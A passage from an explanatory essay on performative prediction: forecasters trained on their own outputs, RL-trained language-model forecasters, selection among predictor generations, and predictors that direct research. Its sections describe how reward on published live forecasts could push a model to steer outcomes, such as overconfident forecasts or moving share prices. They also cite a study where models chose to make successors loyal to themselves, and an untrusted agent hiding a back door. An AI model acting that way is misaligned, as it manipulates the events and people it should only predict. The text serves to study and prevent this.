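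A model's existing users can also give a misleading picture of everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose predictions affect the sample they learn from, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. An app that predicts exercise habits might seem accurate because its users follow its predictions, then fail with new users who resent them. The paper proves a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, but also finds that retraining on affected samples can improve the guarantees on how well a model will do beyond its sample.

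### When a model reads its own forecasts

If a model keeps training on news reports, its training data will eventually include its own forecasts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why the model should not treat those forecasts as evidence.

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every opened box in the records of the expert's choices contains the prize. A model trained on those records then has to choose a box without any information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it treats its choice like one of the expert's, it will predict with certainty that the box contains the prize, when the real chance is one half.

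Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize, $a$ the box opened and $o$ what is inside. A model that treats the choice as evidence calculates

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". A model that treats the choice as its own action leaves out the middle factor:

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

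The missing factor is the chance that the expert would open box $a$ if the prize were at $\theta$. It is evidence of the prize's location only when the expert, rather than the model, chose the box. The last factor remains in both formulas, so the model can still learn from what it finds in the box. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a system can't learn from its own actions, only from their effects.

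The same error could make a forecaster far too confident. Suppose half of all banks are weak, and well-informed analysts publish warnings about 90% of weak banks and 10% of sound ones. Given an analyst's warning, a model should put the chance that the bank is weak at 90%. If the model issued the warning itself on the toss of a coin, the chance should stay at 50%, because the warning carries no information about the bank. A model that mistook its own warning for an analyst's would raise the chance to 90%, and repeating the mistake with a second warning would raise it to 99%.

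The problem disappears when the model's input includes everything the expert saw, because the expert's choice then adds no information. Otherwise, the developers have to mark which entries in the record are the model's own. Ortega and colleagues show that a model can learn to treat its own entries differently from the rest if training uses a different error signal for each kind.

Forecasts from earlier versions need similar care after retraining. If the new version has all the records that the old one used, the old forecast provides no independent evidence about the bank, but the depositors' reaction to it does. Developers who log their forecasts can mark them in the training data, but they will have trouble marking those that journalists have copied into articles without naming the source.

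### Language models rewarded for correct forecasts

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models as forecasters. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that gives a probability for an event and receives the negative Brier penalty as its reward. In one version of the reward, an answer with no usable number received −1, the same as a completely wrong forecast. In another, it received −0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

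*AlphaBet* trains a model to search for evidence as well. The model forecasts the answers to 1,028 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each on several dates before the event, using a news archive that contains nothing published after the forecast date. Training reduced its Brier penalty, summed over all possible answers, from 0.731 to 0.626 on later events.

This is reinforcement learning, but it creates no pressure to steer, because all the events were over before training began. However, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. On old questions, this overconfidence lowers the model's score whenever the model is wrong. On a live question about the bank in the earlier example, it could raise the score, since publishing 100% there scores better than publishing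 the correct forecast of 90%.

Another distortion comes from the training algorithm. A common method called GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The usual version also divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. *AlphaBet* shows that this division can change which probability the training favours. Suppose the evidence supports 70% for one outcome and 30% for the other, and the scores vary twice as much when the second outcome happens. In a large group, training then aims for about 82%, because

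$$\frac{0.7/1}{0.7/1 + 0.3/2} \approx 0.82$$

Subtracting the average without dividing by the spread avoids this. So a proper scoring rule needs a suitable training algorithm even when the forecast can't affect the event.

The choice of proper scoring rule also affects the finished model. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five rules and found that the model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and was best at telling likely events from unlikely ones, while the model trained on the logarithmic score was better calibrated.

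### Why developers want live questions

Resolved questions may appear in the text a model was first trained on, as Xu et al. (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, so the model may already have learned the answers. Live questions rule this out because nobody knows the answers yet.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains models on live questions every day. It collects about 2,000 questions from 72 websites and keeps 500. One is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a certain day will be between 84 and 85°F. At 8 p.m. the model searches the web and gives its probabilities, which the system stores. The next evening the system looks up the answers, calculates the rewards and updates the model. The paper reports that three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

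A forecast can't change the temperature in Dallas, or a share price if it stays in storage until the market closes. But if a company published its share-price forecasts each evening and then trained its model on the results, the model could score better by moving the price. An agent that could also post messages or place trades would have more ways to affect the price.

How quickly such training could detect that steering raises scores depends on how many forecasts are published. In the bank example, publishing 100% earns an average score of 0.892 and publishing 90% earns 0.820. Individual scores vary a lot, so it would take roughly 335 forecasts of each kind for the difference to stand out clearly from chance, at two standard errors. A newspaper that published one forecast a week would need about 13 years. A service that published 500 a day would need less than two days, if people reacted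 to all of them as they do to the bank forecasts.

Developers can mostly avoid both leaked answers and influence by waiting. *AlphaBet* started from a model released in July 2025 and trained it on forecasts dated from August 2025 to February 2026. The original model could not have memorised the outcomes, and the forecasts came too late to affect them. However, a company competing to have the newest forecaster may not accept a delay of some months. Waiting also doesn't resolve Hudson's worry that a model trained only on history may act differently once it can influence events.

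### Training text about how AI behaves

Predictions about AI can become part of a language model's training data. If people write that AI systems will deceive their users, a model trained on that text may start deceiving its users.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems misbehaved for one model and behaved well for the other. Each model then answered questions in which an AI assistant could take a good or a bad action, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

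The researchers wrote the invented documents around one set of questions and kept another set separate. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Questions covered by the documents | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | **9%** | **6%** |

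Text about well-behaved AI had a large effect, and it carried over to new questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so a model that chose badly 51% of the time may have no inclination either way. The increase in bad choices also did not carry over to the new questions. Removing text about AI reduced bad choices on both sets of questions, which suggests that ordinary web text has some influence.

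Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about misbehaving AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when the earlier training data contained a lot of it. A gloomy forecast about AI may therefore partly fulfil itself in the first stage of training and have the opposite effect in the next.

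If people write forecasts about AI only to describe the future, those forecasts influence a model trained on them but don't steer it. A developer who adds a billion words about well-behaved AI to improve a model's conduct is deliberately steering it, perhaps wisely. The same technique would be a problem for a predictor, because someone who asks it how AI systems will behave wants an answer based on evidence, not on the stories its developers added.

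### Choosing which generation to keep

In Bengio and colleagues' design, each training run uses a fixed dataset. A predictor's effects can enter training only in a later run, as ordinary observations, and developers choose among saved copies of the predictor using only the fixed dataset. This removes the reward for steering within a run, but the reward can return when developers compare predictors from different runs.

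Suppose developers have last year's predictor and a newly trained one, and keep whichever has the smaller errors on the enlarged dataset. Part of that dataset describes a year in which people were reading the old predictor's forecasts. If those forecasts made banks easier to predict, the comparison counts that in the old predictor's favor. The comparison seems to follow the rule because the dataset is fixed, so developers who checked only that would miss the problem. The broader ban on selecting predictors for their consequences should still forbid the comparison.

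The pressure depends on how many such choices the developers make. Picking the better of two candidates can at most double the chance of ending up with any particular trait, so ten yearly choices can multiply it by at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024. In the invented figures used earlier for Bengio and colleagues' bound, the chance of a dangerous predictor was at most one in a million. Ten such choices could raise that limit to about one in a thousand.

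That still protects fairly well against an elaborate plan that almost no predictor would have by accident, but it protects very little against a simple tendency. If half of all candidates tend to publish the higher of two self-consistent forecasts, and those candidates have smaller errors in use, a single choice among candidates may be enough to favour them.

If developers redesign a predictor after a bad year, its results in use have shaped the next one, even if no program ever compared the two. Developers need to be able to fix faults, so a practical rule would let them investigate any failure but compare candidates only on records that none of the candidates could have affected, such as river heights, questions resolved before any of them was in use, and forecasts that stayed sealed until the outcome was known. This rule wouldn't bind customers, though. If several companies sell forecasts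 and buyers go to the one with the best record, the buyers will be selecting predictors by results that the forecasts may have affected.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test this with simulated banks like the one in the earlier example, where forecasts of 10% and 90% are both self-consistent and equally easy to get right. The predictor would also have to forecast each bank's share price. In half of the simulations, prices would be steady after a forecast of 10% and erratic after one of 90%, and in the other half the reverse.

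Calm prices are easier to forecast, so training that rewards steering should push a predictor toward whichever forecast leads to calm prices. Merely refitting the predictor doesn't push it that way, because the calmness of share prices doesn't affect whether depositors run.

The researchers would train many lines of predictors for perhaps twenty generations under four policies. The first would replace each predictor on a fixed schedule. The second would keep the predictor with the smallest errors on old records, and the third would keep the one with the smallest errors on the latest records. The fourth would use reinforcement learning on the banks' results. If only the third and fourth policies led to calm prices, Bengio and colleagues' rule would be sound as long as developers chose predictors using old records. If scheduled replacement also led to calm prices, retraining alone would be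 enough to produce steering, and the rule would fail.

A negative result would mean little unless the experiment could detect steering. The researchers could test this by including a few predictors built to steer and seeing whether their share grew when selection used the latest records. They would also need to test models of several sizes, up to large language models, since on the simulated news site only the more accurate recommenders exploited their effect on readers. Simulated depositors react however the programmer decides, so for a convincing result the researchers would still need to repeat the experiment with real people, in a setting where mistakes do little harm, such as forecasting the lunch queue in a university canteen.

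## Whether the separation survives when predictions direct research

In research, a forecast can determine whether an outcome is observed at all, whereas a canteen queue can still be counted even though a forecast may have changed it. A laboratory that can't afford to test all its ideas asks a model which experiments are likely to work, runs the most promising ones and adds the results to its records. The next version of the model learns from those records, which contain nothing about the experiments the laboratory skipped.

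### A hundred candidates and ten tests

Suppose a laboratory has 100 candidate battery materials, 30 of which would work, but can test only ten. It tests the ten that its model ranks highest.

| Materials | Would work | Would fail | Model's forecast of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tested | 8 | 2 | 80% each |
| Ninety untested | 22 | 68 | 5% each |

The laboratory sees only the first row, which covers the ten materials it tested. Eight of them worked, exactly as forecast, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. But it predicted only four or five successes among the other 90, which contain 22 of the 30 good materials. Nobody will discover this error, because the laboratory won't test those 90.

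If the model ranks a bad material highly, the laboratory tests it, and the failure helps correct the next version. But the laboratory doesn't test a good material that the model ranks low, so that error remains. Retraining therefore tends to correct the model's overestimates but not its underestimates.

So far the model has influenced research without steering it, because nobody selected the model for its effect on what the laboratory tests. That changes if the laboratory chooses between models by their accuracy on tested materials. Suppose one model recommends ten small variations on a known material and correctly gives each a 95% chance of success, while another recommends ten unfamiliar materials and correctly gives each a 50% chance. The expected Brier penalties per material are 0.0475 and 0.25, so the laboratory keeps the first model, although it would have learned more from the second.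 It has selected the model partly because the model's recommendations led to predictable experiments. Similarly, a forecaster in a decision market can gain by pushing a patient toward the more predictable treatment.

### How well language models predict results

A model that was nearly always right would miss few good ideas. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of effect sizes in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

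Other results were more uneven. *The AI interviewer* cites a study of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test on published field experiments in which GPT-4 was about 78% accurate overall but did worse on studies of gender or non-Western settings. If this is because less has been published on those subjects, a funder who relied on such a model might neglect them further.

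Predicting the results of AI research is hard, even for experts. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from earlier papers and let it search the literature. The trained model was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while models without this training did no better than guessing. On a harder set of 45 pairs, it was right on 29, and the majority vote of five experts was right on 22.

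All those pairs came from published papers, so they left out ideas that researchers had dropped without publishing. Accuracy fell to 63.6% in a test on 35 unpublished ideas. That drop would be expected if testing on published work overstates accuracy, but the test is too small to establish the cause.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, studied the selection loop. Their model takes a proposed change to the way an AI system is trained or run, and predicts how much the change will help. They had records of 2,653 real experiments. When the model was given records of earlier experiments in the same setting, the average correlation between its ranking of changes and the true ranking rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In a simulated research programme of eight rounds, with three experiments chosen per round, those records increased the best improvement found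 by 15.8%.

Wang and colleagues also measured *regret*, the gain lost by missing the best candidate. When the model chose three experiments out of 16, access to earlier results cut regret by 58% on average. They could calculate regret because they already had the results of all 16 experiments. A laboratory that used the model to save money would run only the chosen three, so it could not calculate its regret. Its best evidence would be a test done before the model went into use, and that test would become less relevant as research moved on to new ideas.

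A laboratory can also use a good predictor in the opposite way, skipping experiments whose results it can predict and spending the money on uncertain ones. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems' judgment about experiments, makes this point and estimates that models have closed half the gap between a simple baseline and the best possible prediction of experiments' scores. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030.

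### Measuring where a forecast is uncertain

Weather services already use forecasts to find where they know too little. Since 1997, a US government jet has flown around threatening hurricanes and dropped instruments that measure wind, temperature and humidity as they fall. One way to plan the route is to look for places where the forecasts in an ensemble disagree about conditions that could affect the storm's track.

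If a forecast's error at some place has variance $s^2$ and the instrument's error has variance $r^2$, combining the two in the best way leaves a variance of

$$\frac{s^2 r^2}{s^2 + r^2}$$

Suppose the instrument's typical error is 1 degree. A measurement cuts the variance from 9 to 0.9 where the forecast is uncertain by 3 degrees, but only from 1 to 0.5 where it is uncertain by 1 degree. If both places matter equally to the storm, the plane should go to the first. NOAA meteorologist Sim Aberson found that the first ten years of flights improved the US global model's track forecasts by roughly 10% to 15% over about the first two days.

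This loop improves the data partly because the forecast determines only where extra measurements are taken, while satellites, balloons and ground stations keep measuring elsewhere. The storm also arrives regardless of where the plane flew, so forecasters find out within days if every member of the ensemble predicted the wrong track. But waiting won't reveal that an untested battery material would have worked.

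### Predicting what scientists should study

The laboratory and the weather service already know their goals, but Khosrowi discusses systems that help set the goals of research. One system he describes generated 4,400 research ideas, which 110 research group leaders rated. They gave nearly a quarter of the ideas 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest. Other systems predict which pairs of concepts that nobody has yet studied together will soon appear in the same paper.

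He asks whether such systems can guide research well and how anyone could tell, what standards they use to judge ideas, whether they can lead to anything truly new, and what they should do about social and moral values. On the first question, he argues that accuracy means something different once scientists read the predictions. Accurate predictions about old papers show that a system has learned something about how scientists choose topics, but accuracy on new papers could also mean that scientists studied what the system predicted.

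A predictive system might speed up work that would have happened anyway, reveal a worthwhile project that nobody would have tried, or save scientists from a useless one. It might also draw them into useless work or crowd out something valuable. A count of correct predictions doesn't distinguish these cases, because it leaves out what scientists would have done without the system.

Khosrowi also objects to treating a likely discovery as one worth pursuing. Two concepts may be likely to appear together in a paper because two well-funded laboratories already collaborate. Recommending the connection for that reason treats a funding pattern as scientific merit. This objection seems right, and it would hold even if the system's predictions influenced no one.

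Khosrowi concludes that the case for deploying such systems is "unsubstantiated", though he doesn't claim that they can never help. He wants developers to specify what their systems predict, simulate how scientists might respond, and run experiments on the speed and diversity of the resulting research. A defender could reply that human committees also favour fashionable topics and well-connected people. Khosrowi answers that automation spreads these biases more widely, which is most worrying if many fields rely on a few systems.

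He also says such systems steer scientists, but a forecast of what scientists will study influences them without steering them, unless somebody selected it to redirect their work. A recommender built to send scientists to neglected topics does steer them, perhaps usefully.

### Whether AI has narrowed science

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined how AI affects the range of topics that scientists study. Among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, they identified 310,957 that used AI. They used a language model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together, and measured how widely batches of papers spread.

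The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often, which suggests that many people were following up the same popular result without building on one another's work. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data. Scientists who used it published about three times as many papers, so they had a personal reason to work in those areas.

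The 4.63% narrowing is a difference between papers that used AI and papers that didn't. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so the figure doesn't show that science as a whole narrowed by that much. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) likewise found AI-supported research concentrated in a few topics in a collection of 227 million works.

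Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured the variety of topics in whole fields by comparing the wording and technical terms of pairs of papers, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. Variety stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the fall began long before chatbots appeared. Health and life sciences seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but most of the narrowing disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about things like licences and authors' roles.

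These results are compatible because papers that use AI can cluster together without much effect on a field in which they are still rare. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) adds that AI use is associated with more novel combinations of ideas, though this depends on how researchers use it. The pattern may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages incremental research by making it easier to work in familiar areas, while only highly capable AI encourages novelty.

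None of these studies isolates laboratories that use a model's predictions to choose their experiments. In the Hao study, scientists mostly used AI to analyse data after they had picked a topic. The evidence therefore gives some reason to expect crowding where data are plentiful, but it doesn't measure the loss in the battery example.

### Moore's law

Gordon Moore's forecast about computer chips helped to direct the chip industry for half a century. In 1965 Moore, who later co-founded Intel, extrapolated from a few years of data and predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. During the 1990s the American chip industry, later joined by companies in Europe and Asia, published a roadmap based on the trend. It listed what each part of the manufacturing process had to achieve each year and marked the problems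 that nobody yet knew how to solve.

A shared date was useful because a new generation of chips needs new light sources, lenses and chemicals at the same time. A lens maker gains little by finishing in two years if everyone else takes three. Suppose any interval from two to four years is technically possible, and each supplier aims for the published date. A published forecast of two, three or four years would then come true, as with the levee fund. Moore came to describe his law as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

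Moore's first estimate may have been only an extrapolation that influenced people. The semiconductor industry's roadmap steered companies and researchers. It set targets for suppliers to meet, which companies could see and argue about, and its list of unsolved problems led researchers to work on them.

However, coordination could not overcome physical limits. The 2001 roadmap projected processor clock speeds above 11 gigahertz by 2010, but heat kept most processors below 4 gigahertz. The long success of Moore's law also does not show that shrinking silicon transistors was the best use of the money, because there was no second chip industry with a different roadmap to compare it with.

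### A predictor that proposes experiments

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes using the Scientist AI to speed up research without building an agent. The system would form competing theories from existing data and propose experiments to tell them apart. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat.

The system would favour experiments with high *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the theories:

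$$I = H(Y) - \sum_k P(T_k)\,H(Y \mid T_k)$$

Here $Y$ is the experiment's result, $T_k$ is a theory, $P(T_k)$ is its probability, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose two theories of why batteries fail are equally likely. If an experiment has a 90% chance of success under both theories, its information gain is zero. If the chance is 90% under one theory and 10% under the other, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A company that just wants a working battery might prefer the first experiment, but the second reveals more about which theory is right.

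Choosing experiments with uncertain results rather than likely successes avoids the worst of the battery laboratory's problem. The system can still miss a good experiment if it is wrongly confident about the result, or if none of its theories allows for what would happen.

People would still have to choose the questions. Information gain doesn't measure importance, so a bit of information about the colour of a beetle counts as much as a bit about malaria. Whoever decides which theories the system compares sets the research agenda, even if the system proposes every experiment. Some informative experiments would also be dangerous. The paper's design would have the Scientist AI check proposed experiments for harm, and would exclude any that tamper with the source of the information.

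A laboratory that always runs the top three experiments in a ranking, instead of having a scientist read it and choose for her own reasons, has built a planner. The Scientist AI's experiment generator is also a planner by the definition used so far, because it chooses experiments for their expected effect on knowledge. Its narrow goal makes it easier to supervise than an agent that pursues profit. But a longer research programme has to balance quick improvements against learning, and Wang and colleagues leave open how to do that. If no person sets the balance, the software will set it by default.

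The paper also suggests using the Scientist AI to study whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and if so how, because an untrusted agent given this task might hide a back door in the design. That is a good reason to prefer an honest predictor, but experiments in AI research may include changes to the predictor's own successor.

Suppose developers test ten of 100 possible changes and use the results to choose between two successors to their current predictor. Only one successor shares the current predictor's undue pessimism about the other 90. The two score equally well because nobody ran the experiments on which their predictions differ. The pessimism can therefore pass from one generation to the next without any hidden goal.

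The paper describes training as having "no feedback loop with the outside world". That is true within a single training run, but in a research cycle, later training data includes results from experiments the system proposed, so its earlier outputs help determine what the next version can learn. Prediction can still remain separate from steering if nobody selects predictors for the research they cause. Even then, honest predictions may keep people away from the evidence that would correct the predictor.

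### Remedies and what they cost

The battery laboratory could test its eight top-ranked materials and two drawn at random from the bottom 90. It would expect 6.9 successes per round instead of 8, a loss of about one working material. After ten similar rounds, it would have tested 20 random materials and found about five that worked, whereas the model's predicted success rate of 5% implies only one. If that rate were correct, five or more successes would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so the result would be strong evidence that the laboratory had been rejecting good materials.

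Whether it is acceptable to choose some experiments at random depends on the experiment. Those that Wang and colleagues collected took an average of about 65 hours on one high-end chip, so an AI company could easily run some at random. A drug company could not give patients a treatment that it expects to fail just to check its model. Wang and colleagues also recommend keeping records of experiments that brought no improvement. This takes fewer resources and helps correct published records, but it can't supply results for experiments that nobody ran.

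To learn how a forecast affects a whole field, a funding agency could show a model's rankings to some review panels, chosen at random, and withhold them from the rest. After several years, it could compare the two groups by the range of topics they funded and the number of useful discoveries that resulted. This would supply the comparison that Khosrowi finds missing. But if the rankings are good, the panels without them will fund worse projects. Scientists also talk to one another, so the rankings would probably leak, and the experiment would then underestimate their effect.

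Using several models could make up for some of the mistakes of any one. In the battery example, one model's top ten missed 22 of the 30 good materials. If three equally good models made independent mistakes, all three would miss only about 12, although testing all their choices could take 30 tests instead of ten. Models trained on the same papers are unlikely to be that independent, and might all miss the same 22. Developers could train each model on different records, but each would then have less training data and would probably predict less well.
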